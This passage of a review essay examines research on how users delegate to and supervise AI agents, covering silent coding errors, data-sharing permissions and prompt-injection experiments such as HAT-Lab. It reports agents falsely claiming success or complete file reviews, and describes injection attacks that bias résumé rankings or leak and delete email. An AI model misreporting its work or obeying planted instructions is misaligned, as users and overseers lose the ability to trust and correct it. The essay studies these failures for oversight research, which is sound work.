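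Students and programmers are unusual users, and sending an email is only one task. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. The researchers wrote 45 short scenarios in nine areas of life, such as travel, personal finance and physical health. For one scenario from each area, each person rated how much of the task an AI should do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all).

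Travel had the highest average, at 2.40, just ahead of communication at 2.37. Mental health and emotional support had the lowest, at 1.51. Most answers fell between the extremes. People chose "the entire amount" in 15.0% of cases and "none" in 16.0%. Both answers were more common than usual for personal finance.

The statistical analysis gives less support than the averages do to the idea that people hold back where failure would hurt. Wheeler and colleagues estimated how each factor was related to delegation with the others held constant. Trust in the agent mattered most, and each extra point of trust went with about 0.47 points more delegation. People also delegated more if they expected to save money or had already used AI for the task. Privacy concern made no detectable difference, and neither did the task's importance for the person's long-term well-being or for the people they cared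 about.

One reason personal stakes did not matter may be that the analysis had already accounted for much of their effect. It compared tasks within the same area of life, which removes the difference between booking a trip and getting help in distress. It also held trust constant, and someone who trusts an agent less with medication because a mistake would be dangerous has already counted that danger in the trust rating. The survey also had no questions about whether an action could be undone or whether others would see it. The result therefore neither refutes nor supports the argument that people respond to how bad a failure would be.

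The main question also began with the condition that an AI system "could do this task for you completely", so the answers are better evidence of what people would like to hand over than of how they allow for failure. Some of their reluctance had nothing to do with failure. People who feared that automation would make life less fulfilling wanted less of it, and someone who writes their own letters because they enjoy it is not misjudging the agent.

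Wheeler and colleagues also asked people who wanted at least some AI involvement to describe how it should work. One wanted it to act "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes". The researchers see a general preference for such limits, which they call bounded autonomy, but only 8.8% of the answers explicitly reserved a right to review, approve or override. All 20 students objected once an email had gone out unseen. People may not think to ask for a confirmation step until they have watched an agent act without one. If so, their answers to hypothetical questions will understate how much control they want.

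### Letting an agent use personal data

Users who give an agent a task usually give it information too. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues recruited 205 people in the US to train an imaginary personal assistant. For each of 20 requests, participants saw the data the assistant proposed to share with an outside tool. They could allow or refuse the sharing, either once or permanently.

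They again shared less when they stood to lose more, choosing "always share" for 55.6% of the data in entertainment requests but 22.2% in finance. Even within travel requests, they gave standing permission to a weather tool in 50.8% of cases, but to a cloud drive, which held documents such as passport scans, in only 17.8%. They withheld a social security number in 46.3% of the cases where the task needed it, which would have stopped the assistant from working.

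In five of the 20 requests, the assistant asked for data it did not need. The researchers had also asked participants which data they thought a task required, so they could compare each decision with what the participant believed and with what the task actually required. The table shows how often participants shared the data.

| | Participant thought it necessary | Participant thought it unnecessary |
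|---|---|---|
| Task needed the data | 89% | 67% |
| Task did not need the data | 78% | 38% |

When participants wrongly believed that the task needed the data, they shared it 78% of the time. They did so even though Wu and colleagues had opened the session with questions about privacy to make them more cautious, and every request carried a warning that the agent or its tools might collect too much. Because the warning appeared on every request, participants could not use it to identify the excessive ones.

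The 38% is harder to interpret. Here participants shared data they had correctly judged unnecessary. This looks like nominal awareness, but much of the overshared data was trivial. For example, participants unnecessarily shared the name of a work chat group in 88.9% of cases, and few people would lose anything by that. Refusing takes some thought, which may not be worthwhile for harmless data. The requests were also invented, so participants risked none of their own data by sharing.

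### Letting an agent spend money

Surveys give conflicting headline figures on how many people would risk letting AI spend their money. ConsumerAffairs (2026) reported in August that 69% of Americans were open to letting AI buy things without asking them to approve each purchase. The figure came from Croud, a marketing agency, and such agencies gain business when retailers believe AI shopping is coming. YouGov found that 56% would not let an AI shop for them at all and another 24% would insist on approving every transaction, leaving about 20% who would accept any independent spending.

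The wording of the questions explains at least some of the gap. Croud counted people who would let AI buy "something" without asking, so someone who would let it reorder only washing powder could say yes. YouGov's respondents could choose to approve every transaction, which suits anyone who likes the convenience but not the risk. The samples may also have differed.

Another YouGov survey, of 1,000 Americans, found 42% likely to let AI make purchases on their behalf. This is compatible with the 20%, even though it is about twice as high. If 56% refuse outright, 44% remain, and more than half of those want to approve each purchase. All 44% count as willing when the question doesn't mention approval.

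The surveys are more consistent about which purchases people would hand over. Croud found the most trust for routine purchases. In the YouGov survey that asked about approval, only 10% of respondents would allow purchases above $25. Another YouGov survey found that about 65% trusted AI to compare prices, while 14% trusted it to place orders. Similarly, the students welcomed advice about internships but wanted to see the email first.

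### The likelihood of failure

Calibrated delegation requires users to consider both how much harm a failure would do and how likely the agent is to fail. These two factors can favor different decisions about whether to delegate a task.

Suppose an agent makes two kinds of booking, and a mistake in either costs $200 to fix. The agent gets one kind wrong 1% of the time and the other 20%. A $6 check that finds 90% of errors saves an average of $1.80 on each reliable booking and $36 on each unreliable one, so only the unreliable kind is worth checking. A user who thinks only of the $200 will treat both kinds the same. Checking both wastes an average of $4.20 on each reliable booking, and checking neither gives up an average of $30 on each unreliable one. The same user will also neglect small jobs that often go wrong. If the agent makes a $20 mistake half the time, the $6 check saves an average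 of $9.

People do respond to how likely they think failure is. Trust, which includes a judgement of reliability, was the strongest influence that Wheeler and colleagues measured. Salerno and colleagues surveyed practitioners and found that 57.0% were more willing to grant permissions to a tool they trusted from experience or reputation, and 31.8% watched an agent less closely after it had performed reliably several times. In the data-sharing study, 68% of participants chose "never share" at least once for ordinary requests, and 78.8% did so for excessive ones, even though there were fewer excessive requests and so fewer chances to choose it.

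It is much less certain whether these judgements are accurate, because none of these studies compared what people handed over with how often the agent failed at each task. The data-sharing study comes nearest. It compared participants' beliefs about whether a task needed the data with whether it did, and beliefs had the larger effect on sharing. Actual need changed the rate of sharing by 11 percentage points when participants thought the data was necessary and by 29 when they did not. Participants' belief that the data was necessary changed the rate by 22 points when it was needed and by 40 when it was not.

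Most users base their beliefs about an agent's trustworthiness on the results they can see and on the product's reputation. Those results don't show silent errors, and neither source reveals much about manipulation.

A user who thinks only about the harm a mistake could do still has some protection against manipulation. If an attacker plants text instructing an agent to forward private mail, a user who insists on approving every message may stop it without ever having heard of prompt injection, provided that the agent asks and the user reads the request. But an attack that only distorts advice doesn't prompt this caution. The students gave their highest trust rating, 3.95, to the comparison of internship offers, because they could accept or ignore it. The hiring manager described by Li and colleagues was also reading a comparison, in this case of job applicants, that had been biased by a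 hidden note in one résumé. The agent hadn't sent or deleted anything, and the manager would make the decision personally. The only reason for suspicion was that the applicants had written the documents the agent was reading.

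## Do users notice when an agent makes a mistake?

*Hedwig* (2026), a paper on how much freedom to give coding agents, surveyed 21 experienced users, and 13 of them named subtle bugs that pass review as a concern. The survey doesn't show whether being aware of such bugs helps users catch them. To find out, researchers have to plant errors and watch what people do.

### An experiment with planted errors

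In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people who knew Python six short programming tasks each. In every task, a coding agent wrote a function into the participant's file. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The code had to pass automatic checks before they could submit it. The instructions said that these checks covered only basic functionality and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

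In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it contained a silent error, meaning that the code broke one of the requirements but still passed the checks. In the remaining two, the code failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. Participants did one task of each kind in a first round, saw the results for their three solutions, and then did three more tasks. The order of the tasks varied between participants.

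One task was to work out what each member of a club owed from a list of approved charges, refunds and cancellations. The code ignored refunds, as it did cancelled charges, instead of subtracting them from the total. If a member paid $50 and later got it all back, the code gave a total of $50 instead of zero. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work might not reveal the error, and a test with a cancelled charge would give the right answer. Participants could find the error by testing only if they thought to try a refund and noticed that the total was too high. They could also find it by reading the code closely.

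### How many errors participants caught

Participants found and fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent errors for which the researchers had a result. When they missed an error, they were usually still confident that the code met all the requirements, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 cases (79%). Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the error.

| Task | What the agent's code did wrong | Errors fixed | Average confidence |
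|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |
| Tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Waiting list | Kept a member's first-listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Equipment | Kept a machine's first-listed status, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Attendance | Left members out of the second class they attended | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Class times | Merged classes that ran back to back | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |

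The 39% is an average over these six errors, and a different six could easily have produced a different figure. People might also do better or worse at work. Four of the agent's six solutions were wrong at first, and participants wore glasses that tracked their eyes, both of which probably made them more careful than usual. But they also had little to lose by missing an error.

The time participants spent on a task was a better guide than their confidence to whether they had caught the silent error. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught it and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, although some of the extra time must have gone on correcting the code. They also spent more of that time without typing, which is consistent with stopping to read or think. Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were also informative, but only relative to their usual rating. The 16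 people who caught one silent error and missed the other rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they caught the error.

Better programmers fixed more of the silent errors. The six beginners fixed 16.7%, the 23 intermediate programmers 39.1% and the seven advanced programmers 57.1%. Experience with AI agents, such as often delegating long tasks to them, made no detectable difference.

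Programming skill does not always help people notice mistakes, however. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026), 86 programmers judged AI-written assertions, which are lines of code stating what a correct result must look like. Neither programming experience nor skill in Python predicted their accuracy. Skill may matter more when people can use it to decide what to try. Participants in the other experiment could run a program and choose what to test, while these programmers had to judge a single line of logic.

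Kaufman and colleagues also counted how often people rejected correct work, which helps distinguish the ability to spot errors from a general tendency to reject. Participants rejected 49.0% of the incorrect assertions and 26.1% of the correct ones (a d′ of about 0.6), so they could tell the two apart only slightly better than chance. They were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong. They took 97 seconds on average to accept an incorrect assertion and 123 seconds to reject one.

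### Where the checks broke down

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they have evaluated the agent's work. Behavioural oversight is what they do to evaluate it, such as reading the code or running tests. Effective oversight is finding and fixing the error. A participant could feel thorough and run several tests without finding or fixing it.

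In 65 of the 71 cases where participants missed a mistake, they did some checking beyond the compulsory automatic checks, so inactivity explains few of the misses. The researchers traced how far the participant got in each case.

| Where the attempt ended | Errors missed |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
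| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the error but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the error but did not fix it | 4 |

More than half of the misses came after general checks that had little chance of revealing the error. One participant said, "I mostly copied the instructions and asked it to handle edge cases," which left the agent to decide what could be wrong with its own work. Another participant noticed that the supplied example never mixed capital and small letters, tested an input that did, and found the error. Participants mainly had difficulty working out what to test. Once they had produced evidence that could reveal the error, they fixed it in 26 of 35 cases.

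Participants fixed 18 of 35 silent errors in the second round, up from 10 of 36 in the first. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but they interpreted the results better. They recognised the error in 19 of the 20 cases where they had evidence of it, up from 11 of 15 in the first round. They also produced such evidence more often, although that increase could be due to chance.

This looks more like learning to check than becoming suspicious, but the comparison between rounds covers only the silent errors, so it cannot show whether participants also began to doubt more of the correct code. They had also just seen which of their first three solutions were wrong, and one said the results suggested "a trap in the questions". People at work seldom learn within an hour whether the results they accepted were right. Even with that feedback, average confidence on the silent-error tasks fell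 only from 4.17 to 4.09.

### After a visible failure

Before the experiment, the researchers interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, and several said they realised they were not checking enough only when something went visibly wrong. One recalled that an AI citing a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". The experiment suggests that this alertness may not last long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors (50%) that came in the task immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when there was one correct task in between.

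The 9.1% comes from only six people, and the 50% from twelve. If those six had caught three more errors, the lower figure would have been 36%. The two groups also faced partly different errors, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. Participants fixed close to 40% of silent errors whether the visible failure came earlier or later in the round. That comparison is less clear because everyone had already seen a visible failure by the second round.

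The rapid fading is therefore a possibility worth testing in a larger study. If it is real, people who use a mostly reliable agent will usually have relaxed again before the next silent error.

### Agents that report success when they have failed

Users would have fewer mistakes to catch themselves if agents reliably reported their failures. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on 361 desktop computer tasks, and it outscored the human reference. It failed 71 tasks and claimed success at the end of 64 of them (90%). Of those false claims, 61 mentioned no obstacle. The agent never declared failure, although it had an action for doing so. Yet it often noted trouble in its reasoning. In one failed run it wrote, "Wait, I've been going in circles," before marking the task as done.

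The agent also claimed success in 267 of its 290 successful runs, or 92%. It made the claim almost as often when it failed, so the claim was very weak evidence of success. Someone who knew only that the agent completed 80.3% of its tasks should have put the chance of success at 80.7% after reading the claim.

Other tests also found agents claiming success on tasks they had failed. Advani (2026, *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*) found that agents that explicitly signal when they are done falsely claimed success in 75.8% of their failures on a set of personal-app tasks. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes an agent that submitted a product return on an altered shopping site. The site sent back a forged success message, and the agent declared the job finished without checking the order status. A customer who relied on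 the agent's report would have expected a refund that was not coming.

A report can also be misleading when most of the work is real. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.2% of them. Some of the errors were minor, such as a miscounted list. In a more serious case, an agent combined two sets of changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the work to the wrong place, so the user's project never received it. The tests were evidence about the code, but they didn't check where it was uploaded.

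*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) compared 12 models' reports on collections of files they were asked to review with records of what they had read. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, it either claimed to have read everything or did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that had read something from every file. The researchers chose demanding collections, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims, so these rates do not apply to everyday tasks.

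Correcting an agent's mistakes depends heavily on the user. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. The agent had misreported its own work in 22.6% of these episodes, and this share grew over time even as the overall rate of episodes fell. In 91.5% of the cases where the logs showed a problem being resolved, the agent acted only after the developer objected. The study could count only problems that developers noticed and complained about, so it doesn't measure how many they missed.

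Users' memories are also an incomplete record of agents' mistakes. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users to describe a time when an agent had let them down, and only about half could give a specific example. The researchers also showed them descriptions of 23 kinds of failure, and each had happened to at least one participant. Participants thought more serious failures were harder to notice. If they are right, the failures users remember will lead them to underestimate how serious failures can be.

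### When it is reasonable not to check

But people often have better things to do than check an agent's work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes shallow review as a rational response when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote. One participant in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues said the tasks "felt low stakes" and not worth more effort. Choosing not to check more carefully in such cases can be a sound decision under the checking rule.

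Suppose that a well-chosen check takes five minutes, roughly the difference in time between the caught and missed errors, and that this time is worth $5. Participants who tested a risk specific to the task fixed the error in 26 of 40 cases, or 65%. Half of the solutions that passed the automatic checks from the start contained a silent error, so the check would pay for itself if an error cost more than about $15. If the agent made a silent error in only one task in 20, an error would have to cost more than about $154. A timetable that merges two classes may cost less than that, but billing software that ignores every refund could soon cost far more.

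Under this rule, relying on the automatic checks alone, as participants did in six of the misses, can be reasonable if little depended on the code. Skipping the check is also easier to justify for beginners than for experts. With the same $5 check and one error in 20 tasks, someone who catches 16.7% of errors should check only when a mistake would cost more than about $600. For someone who catches 57.1%, the threshold is about $175. But the code is no safer when beginners skip the check for this reason, and they might do better to ask someone else to check it or not to delegate the task.

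A level of checking that is reasonable for the person doing it may be bad for others. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a mathematical model of workers who choose whether to give a task to an AI and how much effort to put into verifying the result. In the model, workers who are poor at finding errors can rationally hand over the work and check little or nothing, even when this leaves their employer worse off. Suppose a billing error would cost a programmer $50 worth of trouble and the company $5,000. Neither the beginner nor the expert above would have enough at stake personally to make the check, but the company would want both to make it.

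The rule does less to justify the 23 misses that followed general checks, because those participants had already decided that some checking was worthwhile but chose checks that were unlikely to find anything. It does not excuse the five participants who had evidence of the error in front of them, since examining it properly would have taken almost no effort.

Saving time also doesn't justify being confident in the result. A programmer who knows that the billing code is unchecked can warn a colleague or test it before the first invoices go out, but a programmer who rates the code 5 out of 5 has no reason to do either.

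## Do users notice when an agent has been manipulated?

The programmers who missed silent errors could see the faulty code. Users of a manipulated agent may have less evidence, because an attacker usually wants the result to look normal. In February 2026, Li and colleagues published the largest experiment on whether people notice. They had 303 people do realistic jobs with agents that were under attack in every task, using a platform they built called HAT-Lab (Human-Agent Trust Laboratory).

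### An experiment with manipulated agents

The participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research. Half used AI tools every day, 89% had at least a bachelor's degree, and the largest occupational group was IT and technical workers. Each person did three of nine tasks in a session of about 40 minutes. They were told in the introduction to concentrate on the tasks, and learned the purpose of the study only afterwards.

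One task is the hiring example from earlier, with the participant as the manager. The participant sees a job description and several résumés as PDF files, and has to choose the best candidate. When asked to compare the applicants, the agent ranks them and gives reasons. It puts one applicant first, crediting that person with a superior education or long experience in mathematics. This praise reads like the rest of the answer, and the résumé looks ordinary because the note hidden in it isn't visible. The participant's only clue is that the visible résumé doesn't support the praise. To notice this, the participant has to read the résumés they asked the agent to compare.

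The evidence was easier to see in some other tasks. A cover letter contained one oddly spelled word. An agent comparing taxi fares added $10 to one company's price, which the participant could discover only by looking up the fare elsewhere. In the email task, however, the agent sent personal information to an attacker and then deleted both the attacker's message and its own reply. Some attacks left nothing that a reasonable check would have found, so a low rate of noticing doesn't mean that participants were careless.

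Li and colleagues also compared three warnings, and each participant saw only one of them:

- a one-time notice at the start, similar to a cookie banner
- a constant reminder, with an icon and a short warning beside every reply
- an interrupting alert, which appeared when the agent produced something suspicious and stopped the work until the participant acknowledged it.

### How many attacks participants noticed

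Before the tasks, 97.0% of participants reported moderate to high trust in AI systems to do tasks correctly. About three quarters said they often checked the results, and 96.4% were at least moderately confident that they could spot problems. Neither their confidence nor their stated checking habits predicted how many attacks they noticed. More confident participants noticed 8.0% of attacks, and less confident ones noticed 8.9%. Participants who said they checked often noticed 8.3%, and those who said they checked less noticed 8.2%.

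After the tasks, participants said whether they had noticed anything "unusual or questionable" in the agent's work. Li and colleagues counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

| Warning | People | Tasks | Attacks noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time notice | 183 | 549 | 8.6% |
| Constant reminder | 60 | 180 | 20.0% |
| Interrupting alert | 60 | 180 | 25.0% |

The paper describes the 8.6% as a share of participants, but the figure is only correct as a share of tasks (47 of 549). Across all three groups, 85 people (28%) noticed at least one attack. That is still a poor result, particularly because "unsure" counted as noticing.

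The group sizes are a more serious problem. They are 101, 103 and 99 in the method section but 183, 60 and 60 in the results, and the paper doesn't explain the change. Random assignment makes it reasonable to attribute differences between the groups to the warnings. If some people ended up in the largest group for a reason other than chance, the groups may have differed in more than the warning they saw.

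If the groups were comparable, both stronger warnings helped. The difference between them is only nine attacks and could be due to chance. Only 24% of participants noticed the one-time notice. The interrupting alert was much harder to overlook, yet in three quarters of that group's tasks, participants said they had seen nothing unusual.

Far fewer could explain what had happened. Li and colleagues report that 2.7% correctly identified the attack, but elsewhere they give 2.7% as the share who noticed it among people shown the one-time notice, and 17.2% among those shown the alert. They also report noticing rates of 8.6% and 25.0% for the same two groups, so the lower pair are probably the rates of correct identification. If so, the 2.7% applies only to people who saw the one-time notice, the weakest warning, not to everyone in the study.

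### Did the warnings improve judgement?

Every task included an attack, so no participant worked with an agent that was behaving normally. The experiment therefore can't show how often participants would have called normal behavior unusual, or whether the warnings helped them distinguish it from manipulated behavior.

If people who saw the one-time notice would have questioned 5% of honest results (false alarms), the 8.6% of attacks they noticed gives a sensitivity (d′) of 0.28. If false alarms stayed at 5% with the interrupting alert, sensitivity would rise to 0.97. But if they rose to 17%, sensitivity would still be 0.28, and the alert would only have made people more suspicious. The higher rate of correct identification, if that is what the 17.2% is, suggests that the alert did more than that, although an alert that appears beside suspicious output also shows people where to look.

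Outside the laboratory, the alert would sometimes be wrong. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a collection of 38,675 pairs of attacked and harmless web pages for testing detectors, found that even strong detectors wrongly flag many harmless pages. If one page in 1,000 contained an attack, and a detector caught every attack but also flagged 1% of harmless pages, about ten of every eleven alerts would be false. Users who had seen many false alerts, unlike the participants in HAT-Lab, might well dismiss a real one.

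The benefit of the alert also varied a great deal between tasks.

| Task | Noticed with one-time notice | Noticed with interrupting alert |
|---|---|---|
| Web search with invented citations | 9.8% | 50% |
| Cover letter with an odd spelling | 6.3% | 40% |
| Email that leaked personal information | 9.3% | 15% |
| Taxi comparison with an inflated fare | 7.9% | 15% |

Li and colleagues conclude that an interruption helps when the user can easily check for the problem. Someone who stops to reread a letter can spot a strange word, but rereading a fare comparison won't reveal the true fare. The conclusion is plausible, although only about 20 people did each task with the alert, so 15% is about three people.

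None of these figures show what participants did about an attack. Li and colleagues recorded people's actions on the platform, but their main results come from the questionnaires. A participant who thought the ranking looked odd may still have chosen the top-ranked applicant, and another may have chosen someone else without suspecting anything.

### Why participants missed the attacks

Li and colleagues identify six patterns of thought behind the failures, based largely on participants' comments. The most important is task-focused tunnelling, their term for concentrating on the job, as described earlier. One IT professional missed the warnings because "I was more focused on solving problems". Another is partial verification, where people check the first part of the agent's work and assume the rest is equally good. A student said, "I only checked the first few things if they matched". In the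 résumé task, this could mean confirming the names and job titles but not the claims that decided the ranking.

Two patterns stem from the agent's usefulness. In utility override, people see a risk but accept it because the agent saves so much work. This can be reasonable if they understand the risk and the possible loss is small. In algorithmic adherence, people leave the judgement to the agent because they assume that a system that performs well must also be secure. That assumption is wrong, because a capable agent can produce excellent work from a document that an attacker has altered.

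In the fifth pattern, transparency preference, users tend to see warnings as a sign of a well-made product. In the last, vigilance degradation, good experiences make people less careful. One teacher had believed that AI needed double or triple checking, but decided after the session that "this was just fine".

According to the paper, the patterns reinforce one another. People check an agent less when it is useful, trust it more as nothing appears to go wrong, and eventually hand over their judgement entirely. The comments make this sequence believable, but the experiment did not test it. A 40-minute session can't show how vigilance fades over months, and the researchers did not vary one pattern to see whether it produced the next.

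The statistical analysis has a similar difficulty. People who reported little trust in the agent's output during a task noticed 23.2% of attacks, while the others noticed 7.0%. But participants rated their trust after the task, in the same questionnaire that asked whether they had noticed anything strange, so noticing something could have lowered their trust, rather than low trust making them more likely to notice.

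Li and colleagues also describe an "awareness-action gap", in which users know that a task is dangerous but behave no more safely. Participants rated the medical task as the most dangerous, at 4.33 out of 5, but noticed the attack in that task only 7.3% of the time. The agent misread a depression questionnaire and reported a dangerously high score for a patient who was not severely depressed.

The order of the questions casts doubt on this apparently clear case of nominal awareness. In the paper's example questionnaire, for the cover-letter task, participants first say whether they noticed anything. In the next rating question, they learn that the letter contained manipulated content and rate how severe such a problem would be. If the medical questionnaire followed the same order, the 4.33 reflects what people thought of the attack after they heard about it, not what they knew while working.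 Across the nine tasks, participants were also somewhat more likely to notice attacks in the tasks they rated as more severe, which is the opposite of what the gap would suggest.

### Trust and caution afterwards

Many participants who missed the attacks trusted AI more after the session than before it, and this was more common among those who had seen the two stronger warnings. One said that the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". Warnings could therefore prompt some people to look more closely while reassuring others that someone else was watching. If the reassured users then give the agent access to more of their data, which the experiment did not test, a warning that helps more people notice attacks could still leave these users worse off.

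Among participants who noticed an attack, over 90% of those in the two groups with stronger warnings said they would be more cautious with agents in future. Li and colleagues cite this to support the simulator training they propose.

Participants only said they intended to be more cautious, and they said so minutes after the tasks. Nobody checked whether they later read a résumé more carefully or refused an agent access to their email. Even before the tasks, the people who noticed attacks trusted AI less than the others did (3.68 out of 5, against 3.96), and more of them had seen AI systems go wrong (81% against 65%). Some of their caution may have been a long-standing habit rather than a result of the experiment.

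### Do experts do worse?

Li and colleagues claim that expertise makes people more vulnerable. They argue that specialists concentrate on the quality of the agent's output, which they are good at judging, and take the process behind it for granted. With the one-time notice, participants with advanced technical expertise noticed 6.8% of attacks, while the others noticed 9.6%.

These percentages correspond to 14 of 207 attacks for the experts and 33 of 342 for the other group. If the experts had noticed six more, the gap would have disappeared. If the two groups were equally good at noticing attacks, chance would still produce a difference at least this large about a quarter of the time. The experts also did slightly worse under the other two warnings, but chance could easily produce the combined difference too. The paper reports no significance test for it.

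Experts and non-experts also faced different attacks. Three of the tasks, covering medicine and programming, went to people with relevant backgrounds, so experts may have faced a harder mix. Comparing people on the same task avoids this problem, and experts still did worse on both programming tasks, at 0.0% against 8.1% and 9.1% against 13.5%. But these figures are based on very few people, since the one-time-notice group included only 69 experts across all nine tasks.

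Education provides somewhat stronger support. Participants with a master's degree or doctorate noticed 4.6% of attacks, compared with 10.7% for everyone else, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. However, a higher degree is not the same as expertise in the task, and it may have affected which tasks people received.

Another experiment found that security training offers little protection, but did not find that it does harm. Ryu, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Beware EviLLM*, gave 21 people programming tasks to do with ChatGPT, which wrote code for them to copy. Most were graduate students with formal security training. The researchers had tampered with the participants' ChatGPT account or browser so that the code would contain security flaws. Seventeen participants missed both kinds of planted flaw, and only two reported anything odd. One submitted the flawed code anyway. The other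 submitted clean code but thought the strange text they had noticed was left over from a previous participant's clipboard.

More experienced programmers missed slightly fewer flaws, but the relationship was too weak to distinguish from chance. In the previous section's experiment with planted errors, better programmers also caught more of the agent's mistakes. These results suggest that technical skill is a poor defence against manipulation, but not that it makes people easier to deceive.

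Participants' earlier thoughts about malicious output may have mattered more. Of the 21 participants, 17 told Ryu and colleagues that they had definitely or probably considered that the model might make errors, but 13 had rarely or never considered that its output might be malicious. Participants missed fewer flaws if they had considered this more often. That could easily be a coincidence, because the researchers examined nine factors in a small group. Still, it fits how people look for problems. Someone checking for accidental mistakes will run the code to see whether it works, and code with a planted security flaw usually works.

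### When websites are the manipulators

Supervising an agent can also protect people from manipulation. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied web designs that push visitors into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as an advertising consent box that is already ticked or an extra item that a shop quietly adds to the basket. They built 16 mock websites, each with one such trick, and gave 22 people an ordinary task on every site, like buying paper towels.

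Each participant did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator on the other eight. To simulate supervision, participants watched recordings of Operator at work. They could pause a recording, signal approval by letting it continue, or skip the rest if they disagreed with what Operator was doing.

| Design | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Extra item added to the basket | 70.0% | 100.0% |
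| Advertising consent already ticked | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Consent box with confusing wording | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Subscription that requires data sharing | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Data-sharing clause buried in the terms | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Compulsory registration before commenting | 40.0% | 25.0% |

In Tang and colleagues' results, people supervising an agent avoided the trick more often than people working alone in ten of the 16 tasks, equally often in four and less often in two. In the four unchanged tasks, everyone working alone had already avoided the trick. The paper, however, says that supervising made people less likely to fall for the tricks in 14 tasks. Averaged over all 16, avoidance rose from 72% to 85%. Only about 11 people did each task in each way, so the figures for individual tasks are rough, but the overall direction is fairly consistent.

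The agent was probably responsible for much of this success. In earlier tests without a supervisor, Operator avoided the trick in 11 tasks and stopped to ask the user in the other five. With supervisors, the average avoidance rate was 98% in those 11 tasks but only 54% in the other five, which was still better than the 33% for people working alone. The recordings may not have matched the earlier tests in every detail, but the pattern suggests that users did much better when the agent had already made a safe choice than when they had to make the choice themselves.

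Participants also protected themselves by being cautious, without knowing exactly what was wrong. They often ended a task when the agent did something they disliked, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. In three tasks, giving up was the only way to avoid the trick. This was easy with a recording and a fictional identity, but someone who really wanted a subscription might be less willing to give up.

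Despite this benefit, participants paid less attention when they supervised an agent. They said they had noticed no manipulative design in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% when they worked alone. The difference is small enough to be chance, but their comments also suggest that they noticed less. Several looked only at the item the agent had picked and ignored the rest of the page. One said of the other products, "I did not even see other ones". Another accepted the agent's choice of bin bags, then returned to the site and realised they might be too small. Eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and the web page, sometimes missing an action because the screen changed so quickly. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made its choices.

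### Why the two results differ

The studies disagree partly because Li and colleagues counted how often people noticed manipulation, while Tang and colleagues counted how often people avoided its effects. Supervisors in Tang and colleagues' study avoided more tricks but noticed, if anything, fewer of them. If the researchers had only asked whether participants saw anything deceptive, supervision would have looked useless or slightly harmful. Li and colleagues did not report how many participants hired the wrong applicant, and that figure might have made their results look better or worse than the 8.6% suggests.

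The agents also differed in how often the attacks succeeded. Operator mostly resisted the tricks or asked for help, so participants were supervising an agent that still worked in their interest. In HAT-Lab, which used GPT-4o, the attack had almost always succeeded before the participant saw anything. The attacks worked 98.9% of the time in the researchers' trials. Newer agents resist planted instructions far better, so HAT-Lab shows what users notice after a successful attack, not how often they will encounter one. As successful attacks become rarer, users will also have less reason to expect them.

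The manipulation also appeared in different places. The web designs were meant to influence people, so they had to be somewhere on the page. An unwanted second pack of paper towels is easy to recognise as wrong, but when the trick was buried in long terms and conditions, people did badly even under supervision. *The Obvious Invisible Threat*, an earlier experiment by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), found the same weakness in people browsing without an agent. Of 39 participants, 97.4% consented to malicious privacy policies. An instruction aimed at an agent can be even harder to find than small print, because it never has to appear on the user's screen.

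A traveller watching an agent book a hotel might therefore notice a ticked box for unwanted insurance and stop the payment. But if planted text made the agent quote a rival hotel at $10 more than its real price, the traveller would see an ordinary comparison. Watching the agent more closely would not reveal the true price. They would have to look it up on the rival's website.

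## Does using agents correct users' beliefs?

Most participants in these experiments spent one short session with an unfamiliar agent. People who use the same agent every day for months have a better chance of finding out where it goes wrong. The best evidence that they do find out comes from Anthropic's records of Claude Code.

### How supervision changes with practice

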